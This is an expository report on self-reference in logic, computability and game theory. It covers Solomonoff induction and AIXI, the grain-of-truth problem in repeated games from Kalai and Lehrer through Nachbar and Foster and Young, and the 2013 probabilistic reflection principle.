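# Reflective oracles, probabilistic reflection and the grain-of-truth problem as targets for mathematical proof

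## Background: truth, prediction and self-reference

Reflective oracles, probabilistic reflection and the grain-of-truth problem are connected topics in mathematical logic, computability theory and game theory. They concern systems that reason about systems of their own kind. Examples are a formal theory that assigns probabilities to statements about those same probabilities, a program that predicts programs that can consult it, and a player whose opponents form beliefs about that player's beliefs. Such reasoning easily leads to paradox. All three topics use probability or randomness exactly where a definite answer would contradict itself.

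Game theorists posed the grain-of-truth problem in 1993. The probabilistic reflection principle dates from 2013 and reflective oracles from 2015. In 2016, researchers used reflective oracles to give the first general solution to the grain-of-truth problem. Much of the work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studied the theory of idealised reasoners. The work draws on one argument from logic, some vocabulary for what programs can compute, and one theorem about fixed points.

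### The diagonal argument

Suppose a program P takes the code of any other program and correctly reports whether that program will print 0 or 1. We can then write a program D that obtains its own source code (a standard construction makes this possible for any program), runs P on it, and prints the opposite of the digit P reports. P is therefore wrong about D whatever it reports. This argument doesn't depend on how P works, so giving P more computing power doesn't help.

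At least one assumption about P or D must be false. P may fail to answer for some programs. D may lack access to P, as happens when P is a more powerful kind of device than the programs it predicts. Or P may answer at random when either definite answer would be false, as reflective oracles do.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) presents a version of the argument, due to Shane Legg, that works against any forecaster that gives probabilities instead of predicting the digits outright. Let Q be a rule that gives a probability to the next binary digit, given the digits so far. Let z be the sequence in which each digit is 0 if Q, given the earlier digits, gives 0 a probability below one half, and 1 otherwise. Q never gives the actual next digit a probability above one half, so it gives the first t digits of z a probability of at most 2⁻ᵗ. Yet z involves no randomness,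 and anyone who knew the rule for building it would predict it without error.

In 1933 the logician Alfred Tarski published a theorem about truth whose proof has the same structure. It concerns the language of arithmetic, whose sentences are about whole numbers, addition and multiplication. If every sentence is given a code number, no formula True(n) in that language holds exactly when n is the code of a true sentence. Suppose there were such a formula. By the diagonal lemma, for any formula with one free variable, there is a sentence equivalent to that formula applied to the sentence's own code number. Applying the lemma to "not True(n)" gives a sentence L that holds exactly when True fails for the code of L. If L is true, True holds for its code, so L is false. If L is false, True fails for its code, so L is true. Both cases are contradictory, so no such formula exists. In this proof, True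 corresponds to P, the diagonal lemma to D's access to its own code, and negation to swapping the digits.

The usual remedy is a hierarchy. One can define truth for arithmetic in a stronger language, but defining truth for that language requires a still stronger one. Computability theory has a similar hierarchy. A halting oracle is an imaginary black box that reveals whether a given ordinary program will ever stop, but it does not cover programs that can consult the oracle themselves. These hierarchies do not help a system that has to reason about its equals, because each level covers only the levels below it.

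### Machines that flip coins

A Turing machine is the standard idealisation of a computer program with unlimited memory. A probabilistic Turing machine can also read from an endless tape of fair coin flips, so on a given input it prints each possible symbol with some probability. It may also never stop. For example, a machine might flip one coin, print 0 on heads and loop forever on tails. It prints 0 with probability one half and 1 with probability zero, so its output probabilities sum to one half rather than one.

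To produce a sequence, run the machine again and again with its own past output as input. The resulting probabilities form a semimeasure, which Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, define as a function ν from finite strings to non-negative numbers with

ν(x) ≥ Σₐ ν(xa) for every string x,

where a runs over the symbols that could come next and the empty string has probability 1. If equality holds everywhere, ν is an ordinary probability measure. Take a machine that at each step prints 0 with probability 1/2, prints 1 with probability 1/4, and otherwise hangs. The chance that it prints at least n symbols is (3/4)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. One can make up the loss by rescaling at each step, so that 1/2 and 1/4 become 2/3 and 1/3. This is Solomonoff normalisation, and it is only one of several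 ways to share out the missing probability.

### Four levels of computability

Many of the numbers in this field are uncomputable, some more so than others. Wyeth and colleagues use four levels of computability.

| Level | What some program can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | Print the exact value and stop | The number of primes below x |
| Estimable | Come within any margin fixed in advance | The square root of x |
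| Lower semicomputable | Print guesses that never fall and that converge to the value | The probability that probabilistic machine x ever stops |
| Limit-computable | Print guesses that converge to the value from any direction | 1 if ordinary program x runs for ever, 0 if it stops |

Many authors use "computable" for the second level too, but Wyeth and colleagues prefer "estimable" because they find "computable" ambiguous. In the third example, the program tries more and more strings of coin flips for longer and longer, and adds up the probability of those on which the machine has stopped. The total rises towards the right value, but nobody can tell how far it still has to rise. In the fourth, the program starts with the guess 1 and switches to 0 if x stops. It changes its guess at most once, but however long it has gone without changing, an observer can't be sure that it won't.

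Each level contains the ones above it in the table. Leike describes limit-computability as having an "anytime algorithm", which a user can interrupt at any point for a provisional answer. Limit-computability is the highest level that an ordinary Turing machine can approach. Leike argues that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit-computable, since otherwise no real program could approximate it.

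Wyeth and colleagues prove that a semimeasure comes from some probabilistic Turing machine if and only if its next-symbol probabilities are lower semicomputable. One direction uses the same argument as the halting example. The other can be proved by constructing a machine that treats the interval from 0 to 1 as a strip of paper. Whenever the lower bound for a symbol rises, the machine paints an unpainted piece of the strip, as long as the rise, in that symbol's colour. It reads its coin flips as the binary digits of a point on the strip, and prints a symbol once the point is certain to lie in that symbol's colour. If the point lies in the part that stays blank, the machine runs for ever, so the length of the blank part is the lost probability.

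When the probabilities sum to exactly one, lower bounds also give upper bounds. With two symbols, for example, a lower bound of 0.6 on the first implies an upper bound of 0.4 on the second. The probabilities can therefore be bounded ever more tightly from both sides, which makes them estimable. Much of the later mathematics depends on this difference between measures and semimeasures, whose probabilities can sum to less than one.

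### Learning from a mixture

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis ν assigns probabilities to sequences and has a positive prior weight w(ν), and the weights sum to at most one. The learner's forecast is the mixture ξ(x) = Σ w(ν)ν(x). After each observation, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave the observation, then divides by the probability the mixture gave it. For example, if the hypotheses about a coin are "always heads" and "fair", each with weight one half, then after ten heads in a row "always heads" has weight 1024/1025.

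The mixture can never do much worse than any hypothesis in it, because ξ(x) ≥ w(ν)ν(x) for every string x. This property is called dominance. One assignment dominates another if, for some fixed c > 0, it is at least c times the other on every string. (This is unrelated to dominant strategies in game theory.) Suppose the true hypothesis predicts a single binary sequence with certainty, and the learner always bets on the digit that the mixture considers more likely. When a bet is wrong, the mixture gave the true digit a probability of at most one half, so the mixture's probability for the true sequence at least halves. That probability can't fall below c, which here is the true hypothesis's weight, so the learner makes at most log₂(1/c) wrong bets. If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of one in a thousand, the learner makes at most nine mistakes over the whole sequence.

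David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a convergence theorem for random data in 1962. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, state it for mixtures. If the mixture dominates the process that generates the data, its forecasts of the whole future converge to the true probabilities with probability one. The process needn't be stationary, so it may include other agents who are learning too. The theorem also holds under a weaker condition, absolute continuity, which requires every event to which the mixture gives probability zero to have true probability zero.

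Solomonoff induction uses a mixture, usually written M, over all lower semicomputable semimeasures. Each hypothesis ν gets weight 2 to the power −K(ν), where K(ν) is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν, so simpler hypotheses get more weight. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, note that Solomonoff induction converges to correct beliefs on data from any computable measure. However, M is only lower semicomputable, and its predictions of the next symbol are only limit-computable. The sequence z shows why M can't be computable. If M were computable, the z built against it would be computable too, and would be among the hypotheses with some weight w > 0. By dominance, M would then give the first t digits of z a probability of at least w, but the construction of z keeps that probability at or below 2⁻ᵗ,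 which is a contradiction once t is large enough that 2⁻ᵗ < w.

Solomonoff induction can represent a copy of itself in a narrow sense. Meulemans and colleagues point out that M is lower semicomputable and therefore one of its own hypotheses. But the class lacks a world in which something acts on the forecasts, such as z. If any hypothesis kept its probability for z above a fixed positive number, M would too, and this would violate the bound 2⁻ᵗ. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, attribute the problem to the hierarchy of oracles. A predictor needs a halting oracle to avoid hanging when one of its hypotheses hangs, but a halting oracle decides halting only for machines that lack one.

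AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends the scheme from prediction to action. At each step the agent chooses an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. It holds a Solomonoff-style mixture over all lower semicomputable environments and takes the action with the highest expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. Exact AIXI is harder to compute than its mixture because two actions may have equal value, and detecting an exact tie is harder than telling which of two unequal values is larger. Leike places exact AIXI at most one level above limit-computable, while *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) gives a limit-computable version that comes within any chosen ε of the best value. Either way, a world that contains a second AIXI is not lower semicomputable, so it lies outside the first one's hypotheses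 and the convergence theorem no longer applies. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but is not part of the game.

### Equilibria and fixed points

In game theory, a strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history of play. Researchers in reinforcement learning call it a policy. A best response is a strategy that maximizes a player's expected payoff given the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε in expected payoff by changing only their own strategy.

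Matching pennies is the standard small example. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a penny from the second if the coins match and loses one if they differ. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because the loser would always do better by showing the other side. The second player is in D's position, with the first as the predictor. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal chances. If the first player shows heads 51% of the time and the second still chooses with equal chances, the second can gain an average of 0.02 pennies a round by switching to always showing tails, so this pair of strategies is a 0.02-Nash equilibrium.

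John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, and one of his proofs uses a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani published in 1941. Let S be a non-empty set that is closed, bounded and convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and let φ assign to each point x of S a non-empty convex subset φ(x) of S. Suppose also that the graph of φ is closed, meaning that if pairs (x, y) with y in φ(x) approach a limit, the limit is also such a pair. Then some point x lies in its own set φ(x). In Nash's proof, a point x specifies one strategy for each player, and φ(x) is the set of all points in which every player's strategy is a best response to x.

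The theorem is easy to see in one dimension. Let S be the interval from 0 to 1, so that the graph of φ lies in the unit square. The graph starts at the left edge, on or above the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, and ends at the right edge, on or below it. Where the graph jumps, it includes both ends of the jump because it is closed, and the vertical segment between them because the values of φ are convex. The graph therefore has no gaps, so it meets the diagonal at some point (x, x), which means that x belongs to φ(x). For instance, let φ(x) be 1 when x is below one half, 0 when x is above it, and the whole interval when x is one half. This graph meets the diagonal only on the vertical segment at one half, and would miss it if that segment were removed.

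The existence proofs for the reflection principle and for reflective oracles need a fixed-point theorem that allows infinitely many coordinates, which Irving Glicksberg and Ky Fan proved. Fixed-point theorems of this kind guarantee that a fixed point exists but don't give a general way to compute it.

### What makes a good proof target

A proof target is a mathematical statement precise enough that someone could check a proof or refutation of it line by line. Not every such statement is worth the effort, so from here on this report applies its own test to open problems. The test has three conditions: every term is defined, the answer does not depend on a choice that researchers can reasonably dispute, and a proof would settle the question that motivated the statement.

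The informal version of the grain-of-truth problem fails the first condition. Meulemans and colleagues pose it as finding a "large" class of environments with a certain property, but nobody can show that a proposed class is too small until someone defines "large".

The other two conditions are easier to miss. Suppose every second digit of a sequence copies the digit before it, while an adversary picks the rest. Wyeth and Hutter, drawing on earlier work, report that if Solomonoff induction uses the plain mixture, the probability it assigns to the copied digits never converges to one on some such sequences. After Solomonoff normalisation, it always does. A claim that Solomonoff induction learns to predict the copies is therefore not a target for proof until it specifies how to treat lost probability. Even then, the third condition fails, because Wyeth and Hutter wanted to know about an agent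 that chooses the uncopied digits itself, as its actions. Such an agent may never produce the sequences on which the plain mixture fails, so the theorem about the adversary, though correct, leaves open whether the agent learns to behave well.

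## The grain-of-truth problem in game theory, 1993–2005

Game theorists often predict that players will end up in a Nash equilibrium, but the definition of equilibrium gives no reason why they should. A common justification is that players who meet repeatedly learn what to expect of each other. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) proved a theorem of this kind for perfectly rational players, under an assumption about their initial beliefs. The grain-of-truth problem arose from attempts to justify that assumption.

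### What Kalai and Lehrer proved

The players repeat a fixed game, such as matching pennies, forever, and everyone sees every action. Each player knows their own payoffs but needn't know anyone else's. A payoff in round t counts δᵗ⁻¹ times as much as one in the first round, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1 (patient players have a larger δ). Each player starts with a probability distribution over the others' strategies for the whole repeated game, chooses a best response to this belief, and updates the belief by Bayes' rule as play goes on.

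The players' actual strategies together generate a true probability distribution μ over infinite sequences of play. Each player i expects a distribution μᵢ, given i's own strategy and i's belief about the others. Kalai and Lehrer assume that μ is absolutely continuous with respect to every μᵢ, so no player assigns probability zero to an event that has positive probability under μ. Then, for every ε > 0, with probability one there comes a time after which the players behave almost exactly as they would in some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

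The proof starts from Blackwell and Dubins's convergence theorem, introduced in the background section. In the form given in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, the theorem is that the largest gap between forecast and true probability, over all future events, shrinks to zero. The argument uses the ratio μ(h)/μᵢ(h), where h is the history so far. Each round multiplies this ratio by the true probability of what just happened, divided by the probability that player i gave it. Absolute continuity ensures that, with true probability one, the ratio converges to a finite positive number. This requires the factors to approach one, which means that i's forecasts approach the true probabilities.

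The remaining step is to show that best responses to accurate forecasts form an approximate equilibrium. This needs proof because players can forecast play perfectly and still be wrong about what would have happened if they had acted differently.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, suppose that two players both get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with −1. Let the discount factor δ be 0.6. Each player would cooperate whatever the other did, but wrongly believes that the other would answer a single defection by defecting for ever. Cooperating for ever is worth 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5, and defecting seems to be worth 4 now and nothing later, so both cooperate and neither discovers the mistake. Their actual strategies are not an equilibrium, since permanent defection would really earn 4 a round, or a discounted total of 10. But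 if we replace each strategy with the one the other player expects, the observed play stays the same and the new pair is an equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer's proof does this in general, changing strategies only at histories that play doesn't reach. The theorem is therefore about how people play, and does not imply that they learn each other's strategies.

### Two versions of the condition

An earlier version of the paper, Kalai and Lehrer (1990), used a stronger assumption, which gave the problem its name. A player's belief contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategy that the opponent actually uses. If that probability is w, then μᵢ is at least w times μ on every history, so μᵢ dominates μ.

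Absolute continuity is weaker. Suppose a player is certain that the opponent flips a fair coin, while the opponent actually shows heads in round t with probability 1/2 + 1/(2(t+1)), so 3/4, then 2/3, then 5/8. The belief gives the true strategy no weight. It doesn't dominate the truth either, because heads in all of the first n rounds is (n+2)/2 times as likely as the player thinks, and this factor grows without limit. Yet absolute continuity holds, because if the coin really were fair, the average square of the ratio of true to believed probability would stay below 2 however long the game went on. This bound ensures that any event the player gives probability zero does have probability zero.

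Even absolute continuity is more than a player needs to forecast the next round. Suppose the opponent shows heads with probability 0.3 in every round, and the player's belief about this number is spread evenly between 0 and 1. After k heads in t rounds, the player forecasts heads with probability (k+1)/(t+2), which converges to 0.3. Game theorists call this convergence of next-round forecasts to the true probabilities weak merging. Absolute continuity fails here because the player gave probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.3. Weak merging is still enough for the second step of the proof, since discounting makes the distant future unimportant.

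Every version of the condition compares a player's belief with strategies that are themselves best responses to beliefs. To check it, we need to know what the players do, which depends on what they believe. We can avoid this circularity by looking for a class of strategies that always contains best responses for players who spread their beliefs over the whole class. Wyeth and colleagues note that a single equilibrium strategy for each player forms such a class, but then the players have nothing to learn.

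### Grim triggers: a small class that works

Kalai and Lehrer gave a better example, using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Let gₖ be the strategy that cooperates for the first k rounds, or until anyone defects if that happens sooner, and then always defects. The class contains g₀, which always defects, g₁, g₂ and so on, and g∞, which is never the first to defect.

Ann and Bob are two players with the payoffs and discount factor from above but different beliefs. Ann gives probability 3/4 to g∞, 1/8 to g₀, 1/16 to g₁, 1/32 to g₂, and so on, halving each time. Bob is nearly sure that the other player will cooperate for exactly three rounds, so he gives probability 9/10 to g₃ and spreads the remaining 1/10 in the same proportions as Ann. The table gives the total discounted payoff that each expects from various strategies.

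| Strategy | Ann expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| g₀ | 3.50 | 3.95 |
| g₁ | 3.58 | 4.32 |
| g₂ | 3.69 | 4.54 |
| g₃ | 3.78 | 3.91 |
| g∞ | 3.93 | 3.73 |

Ann's best response is g∞. Bob's is g₂, because he wants to defect one round before the defection he expects. Neither could do better with a strategy outside the class. Once anyone has defected, every possible opponent defects forever, so the best reply is to do the same. Before that, both players have always cooperated, so the only decision is when to defect for the first time, and the class contains a strategy for every possible round. This argument doesn't depend on the probabilities in the players' beliefs, so the class contains a best response to any belief over its strategies.

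If Ann and Bob play each other, they cooperate twice, Bob defects in round three, and both defect forever from round four. Ann gave Bob's strategy, g₂, a probability of 1/32, so her beliefs contained a grain of truth, and after round three she forecasts the rest of the game perfectly. Bob does too, though he never finds out whether Ann was playing g₃ or g∞. Two players with Ann's beliefs would cooperate forever, and each would become more confident that the other is playing g∞, giving it a probability of 6/7 after one round, 12/13 after two and 24/25 after three.

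Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that the class stops working if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last action. With the payoffs above, the best response to a known tit-for-tat player is to alternate, defecting in odd rounds and cooperating in even ones. This earns 5.31, while permanent cooperation earns 5 and permanent defection earns 4. A player who is almost certain of facing tit-for-tat will therefore choose a strategy that is neither tit-for-tat nor any gₖ. We could add the alternating strategy too, but then we would have to find best responses to beliefs that include it.

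### Why two large classes fail

If the class includes every strategy, it contains its best responses, but no prior can give every strategy in it positive probability. A prior can give positive probability to only countably many strategies (at most ten can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on), and there are uncountably many. Nor can any way of spreading the belief make forecasts accurate against every opponent. In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1996) turns the sequence z from the background section into an opponent against whom a given forecasting rule is wrong by at least 1/2 in every round.

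The class of all computable strategies includes every strategy that can be written as a program, and it is countable, so a prior can give every member positive weight. But the best responses to such a prior lie outside the class. Nachbar's argument for this is short in matching pennies. Suppose the player who wants the coins to match uses a computable strategy s that never randomizes. Another computable strategy runs the same program and shows the opposite side each time. The matcher's prior gives this strategy positive probability, so by the merging theorem the matcher would come to predict its moves if the opponent used it. The matcher would then expect to lose every round by continuing with s, whereas flipping a fair coin would break even on average. So s is not a best response, or even a nearly best one, and the same argument applies to every such s.

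A program that can compute its beliefs can come close to a best response by working out the probabilities for a limited number of rounds and solving that shorter game. In matching pennies with δ = 0.9, for example, everything after the next 66 rounds is worth less than a hundredth of a penny. But no program can compute a belief that gives weight to every computable strategy. If one could, we could use it to generate a list of programs covering all of them, and then define a computable strategy that is not on the list by doing the opposite of the nth strategy in round n. A player with such broad beliefs therefore has to be more powerful than the opponents in the class.

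### Nachbar's theorems

Nachbar showed that the problem extends beyond computability. The 1996 version of his paper, published in *Econometrica* in 1997, starts with a set of "conventional" strategies for each player. It requires that players learn to predict each other whenever both use conventional strategies, and that each have a conventional best response. The sets must also be "neutral", which mainly means that they treat both players alike, include trivial variations on their members, and don't depend on the payoffs. In many games, no beliefs meet all these conditions. According to the published abstract, optimizing players whose beliefs are neutral will each choose "a strategy that his opponent was certain would not be played".

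In Nachbar's smallest example, two people play matching pennies, and each considers only three strategies possible: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin every round. They give the fair coin probability 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each. The fair coin breaks even whatever the opponent does. The matcher can do slightly better with a plan outside the three strategies, choosing anything in round one and copying the opponent's first move from then on. This gains an average of 0.02 pennies a round if the matcher's beliefs are right. Similarly, the other player can show the opposite of the matcher's first move in every later round, a plan that is also outside the three.

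Now suppose the matcher starts with tails and the opponent with heads. From round two on, both show heads. The matcher sees only heads and correctly concludes that heads will continue. The opponent sees tails followed by heads, which rules out both constant strategies, and becomes certain that the matcher is flipping a fair coin. The opponent loses every round from then on and sees no reason to change. Every other pair of first moves also leaves one of the players in this position.

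Nachbar's *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003, published in 2005) gives a cleaner and more general theorem about a set of strategies for each player and four conditions.

- **Learnability.** If both players use strategies from the sets, each player's forecasts for the next round become accurate, except perhaps in a vanishing fraction of rounds.
- **Caution and symmetry.** Take any non-random strategy in one player's set and any rule that translates that player's actions into the other's. The other player's set contains a non-random strategy that, in almost every round, plays the translation of what the first strategy plays.
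- **Purity.** For some fixed ξ > 0 and every strategy in a set, the set also contains a non-random strategy that only ever takes actions to which the original gives a probability above ξ.
- **Consistency.** For every ε > 0, each player has a strategy in their own set that stays within ε of the best possible payoff after every history they consider possible.

Nachbar combines caution, symmetry and purity into one condition called CS. It requires translations because they add little complexity. If a strategy is a machine that turns histories into actions, a translated strategy is the same machine with new labels on its outputs, and a careful player has little reason to rule it out. The usual limits on complexity, such as bounded memory or computability, all produce sets of strategies that satisfy CS.

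The theorem states that learnability and CS together make consistency impossible. It holds for players of any patience if the payoff a player can guarantee with one fixed action is lower than the payoff to which an opponent can hold them by randomizing. In matching pennies, these payoffs are −1 and 0. For sufficiently impatient players, it is enough that neither player has an action that is best whatever the other does.

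Any two of learnability, CS and consistency are easy to satisfy in matching pennies. A set containing only the fair coin is learnable and consistent, but violates CS. The set of all strategies satisfies CS and is consistent, but isn't learnable. If each player believes that the other shows heads with some unknown fixed probability, the strategies are learnable and satisfy CS, but consistency fails because a best response depends on what the player has seen and so has no fixed probability.

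The proof uses what Nachbar calls an evil twin of a strategy, which is an opposing strategy that would make the player realize their own strategy was a mistake if they learned to predict the resulting play. In matching pennies, the evil twin of a non-random strategy beats that strategy every round. By caution and symmetry, the opponent's set contains the evil twin, and by learnability the player would learn to predict it. The player would then expect to lose, whereas flipping a fair coin would break even, so the original strategy wasn't a best response.

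Strategies that randomize need another step, because no opponent can beat a fair coin. If a randomizing strategy is within ε of the best payoff, then any non-random strategy that uses only actions the randomizing one takes with probability above ξ is within ε/((1 − δ)ξ) of the best. With ε = 0.001, δ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.4, this bound is 0.025 pennies. By purity the set contains such a non-random strategy, and its evil twin would make it lose about 10 pennies in discounted total, which contradicts the bound. So as long as purity holds, players can't avoid the problem by both randomizing and settling for nearly best responses, a possibility the 1997 paper had left largely open.

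The grim-trigger example doesn't contradict the theorem. Defecting is the best action in the prisoner's dilemma whatever the other player does, so the theorem doesn't apply to that game. The class isn't cautious either, since it contains no strategy that defects first and cooperates later.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem does not require purity or caution, though both are reasonable requirements, and the class constructed in 2016 does contain its own best responses. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, questions learnability instead, arguing that players need to be able to predict optimal play, not every pair of strategies they consider possible. Weakening learnability in this way makes consistency possible in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games.

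### Foster and Young's theorem

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, make no assumptions about classes of strategies and don't require players to use Bayes' rule. They take matching pennies and add a small random amount to each of the eight payoffs (one for each player in each of the four outcomes). These amounts are drawn independently from a continuous distribution between −λ/2 and λ/2, once, before play begins. Both players know the distribution, but each sees only their own payoffs. The players can have any discount factors below one and any forecasting rules based on observed actions. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of their next-round forecasts tends to zero, which allows for occasional bad forecasts.

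The theorem states that if λ is small enough, then for almost every draw of the payoffs, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict, and play doesn't come close to a Nash equilibrium. The result also holds for other two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium gives every action positive probability.

The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in definite choices, so if both players forecast accurately and respond optimally, at least one of them must randomize. But a rational player randomizes only when both actions have the same expected payoff. Suppose the matcher forecasts heads with probability one half. The expected payoffs are then equal only if the two random amounts in the matcher's payoffs for heads add up to the same total as the two for tails, which has probability zero when the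 random amounts are continuous. Any other forecast gives a similar equation. There are only countably many finite histories, and hence countably many forecasts, none of which depends on the private payoffs, so the probability that any of these equations ever holds is still zero.

The proof is longer for patient players, because they may accept a worse payoff now for the sake of later rounds. Foster and Young suppose that both players learn to predict, and consider a long stretch of rounds in which the players' forecasts are almost right. The game is nearly zero-sum, so the players' expected payoffs must add up to roughly zero. Each can also secure roughly zero by flipping a fair coin, so neither can expect to gain more than a small multiple of λ. If either player were nearly certain to choose a particular action, the other would foresee it and could gain more than that, so both must randomize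 in every round of the stretch.

A player who randomizes throughout the stretch must be indifferent between always showing heads and always showing tails during it, with optimal play afterwards in both cases. Foster and Young change the player's two payoffs for heads by the same amount and hold the others fixed. If the stretch is long enough, the advantage of heads over tails increases with these payoffs, so it is zero for at most one value of the change. The probability of drawing that value is again zero.

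Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, like Foster and Young's, covers players who do not know each other's payoffs, but the two results are compatible. Absolute continuity would give both players accurate forecasts, so in Foster and Young's setting it must fail for at least one player for almost every draw of the payoffs.

### How game theorists read these results

Critics accepted Kalai and Lehrer's theorem as correct but disputed how much it explains. Nachbar concluded in 1996 that if players are to predict each other and also respond optimally, their beliefs must already be substantially coordinated before the first round, and the theory of learning was supposed to explain that coordination. He also stressed that his own theorem shows only that caution is not enough to guarantee successful learning, not that learning must fail or is even likely to.

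Foster and Young went further, concluding that in some situations perfectly rational agents cannot learn to predict each other just by watching. They added that an outside observer might still see equilibrium. In fictitious play, each player expects the opponent's past frequencies to continue and responds optimally. If both players in matching pennies do this, the long-run frequencies converge to half heads and half tails. The players may never randomize, and their forecasts of each other may stay poor, but their average behaviour matches the equilibrium.

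A remark in Nachbar's 2003 paper weakens the case for Foster and Young's reading. When players have private payoffs, expecting them to forecast what a particular opponent will do can be too demanding. They could instead be expected to forecast the opponent's behavior accurately when it is averaged over all the payoffs the opponent might have. Each possible opponent may choose heads or tails with certainty and still look like a coin flip to someone who can't see their payoffs. By this standard, players can learn to predict and respond optimally at the same time. So Foster and Young's theorem is correct, but whether it shows a failure of learning depends on what we want players to learn.

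Nachbar cites Ken Binmore, who warned in 1987 that the idea of a perfectly rational player might face problems like the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems. He also credits the statistician Philip Dawid, who observed in 1985 that a Bayesian with a sufficiently varied set of hypotheses will have a forecasting rule more complicated than any of them. When Leike and colleagues took up the problem in 2016, the only classes of strategies known to have a grain of truth were still small ones, such as the grim triggers.

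## The probabilistic reflection principle of 2013

A reasoner forming beliefs about its own beliefs runs into trouble similar to that of players in a repeated game, who need beliefs about one another's beliefs. In 2013, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google proved in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* that a reasoner's beliefs about its own beliefs can be accurate to within any margin of error. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, which announced the result, called it a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

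In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky (2013) explained the problem the group wanted to solve. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, if a theory of arithmetic proves "if θ is provable, then θ is true", it already proves θ. So a consistent theory can't prove in general that its own proofs are sound. It can do this only for weaker theories. An AI system that insisted on proving its successor's reasoning sound would seemingly have to give the successor a weaker theory than its own, and the successor would have to do the same in turn. Christiano suggested that a system that can't contain its own truth predicate might still contain its own probabilities. The four spent a week-long workshop proving that one version of this idea after another failed. A day after the workshop was due to end, they found one that seemed to work. Yudkowsky added that this did not yet solve the problem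 of successors.

### Coherent probability assignments

Let L be a first-order language, the standard kind of formal language in mathematics, and let T be a consistent theory in L that includes the basic facts about whole and rational numbers, such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. Let L′ be L with one added function symbol, P. Each sentence φ of L′ has a code number, written 'φ', so L′ has sentences such as P('φ') < 1/2, where φ may itself contain P.

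ℙ is a function that gives every sentence of L′ a real number, its probability. The similarly named P is only a symbol, and its meaning varies from model to model. A model is a mathematical structure that gives every symbol a meaning and so makes each sentence true or false. The goal is to find a ℙ that P describes correctly.

The function ℙ is coherent if there is a probability measure μ over models such that, for every sentence φ,

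ℙ(φ) = μ({M : φ is true in M}).

So ℙ(φ) is the chance that φ is true in a model drawn at random. Four rules amount to the same thing:

- every value lies between 0 and 1;
- logically equivalent sentences have the same value;
- logically valid sentences have the value 1;
- ℙ(φ) = ℙ(φ and ψ) + ℙ(φ and not ψ) for all φ and ψ.

The paper's draft left out the first two. Readers of *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, a guide to the paper, noticed this when they could not even derive that "p and q" is as probable as "q and p".

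We can get from the rules back to a measure by building a theory at random. We go through all the sentences of L′ in some order and add either the sentence or its negation, each with the probability that ℙ gives it conditional on everything added so far. The finished theory is consistent and decides every sentence of L′. It contains φ with probability ℙ(φ), and like every consistent theory it has a model.

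Coherence rules out giving probability 1 to whatever T proves, 0 to whatever it refutes and 1/2 to the rest, as one reader suggested. Another reader replied with three statements of set theory: the axiom of choice is false; the axiom of choice is true and the continuum hypothesis is false; both are true. The standard axioms without choice neither prove nor refute any of these, so each would get probability 1/2. But exactly one of the three holds in any model, so their probabilities must add up to 1.

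However, coherence does not constrain what ℙ implies about itself. A coherent ℙ can assign probability 1 to φ and also to the statement that P('φ') is zero.

### The principle

The reflection principle supplies the missing constraint. For every sentence φ of L′ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < ℙ(φ) < b, then ℙ(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

For example, if ℙ(φ) is 0.62, then ℙ assigns probability 1 to the statement that P('φ') lies between 0.6 and 0.7, and also to the statement that it lies between 0.6199 and 0.6201. The endpoints are rational because the language has a name for every rational number but cannot have one for every real number.

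The 2013 theorem is that, for any T as above, some coherent ℙ gives probability 1 to every axiom of T and satisfies the reflection principle. The principle gives infinitely many separate certainties, one for each choice of φ, a and b, but it doesn't make ℙ certain of a single sentence that sums them up. The next section shows that no such ℙ can be certain of that sentence.

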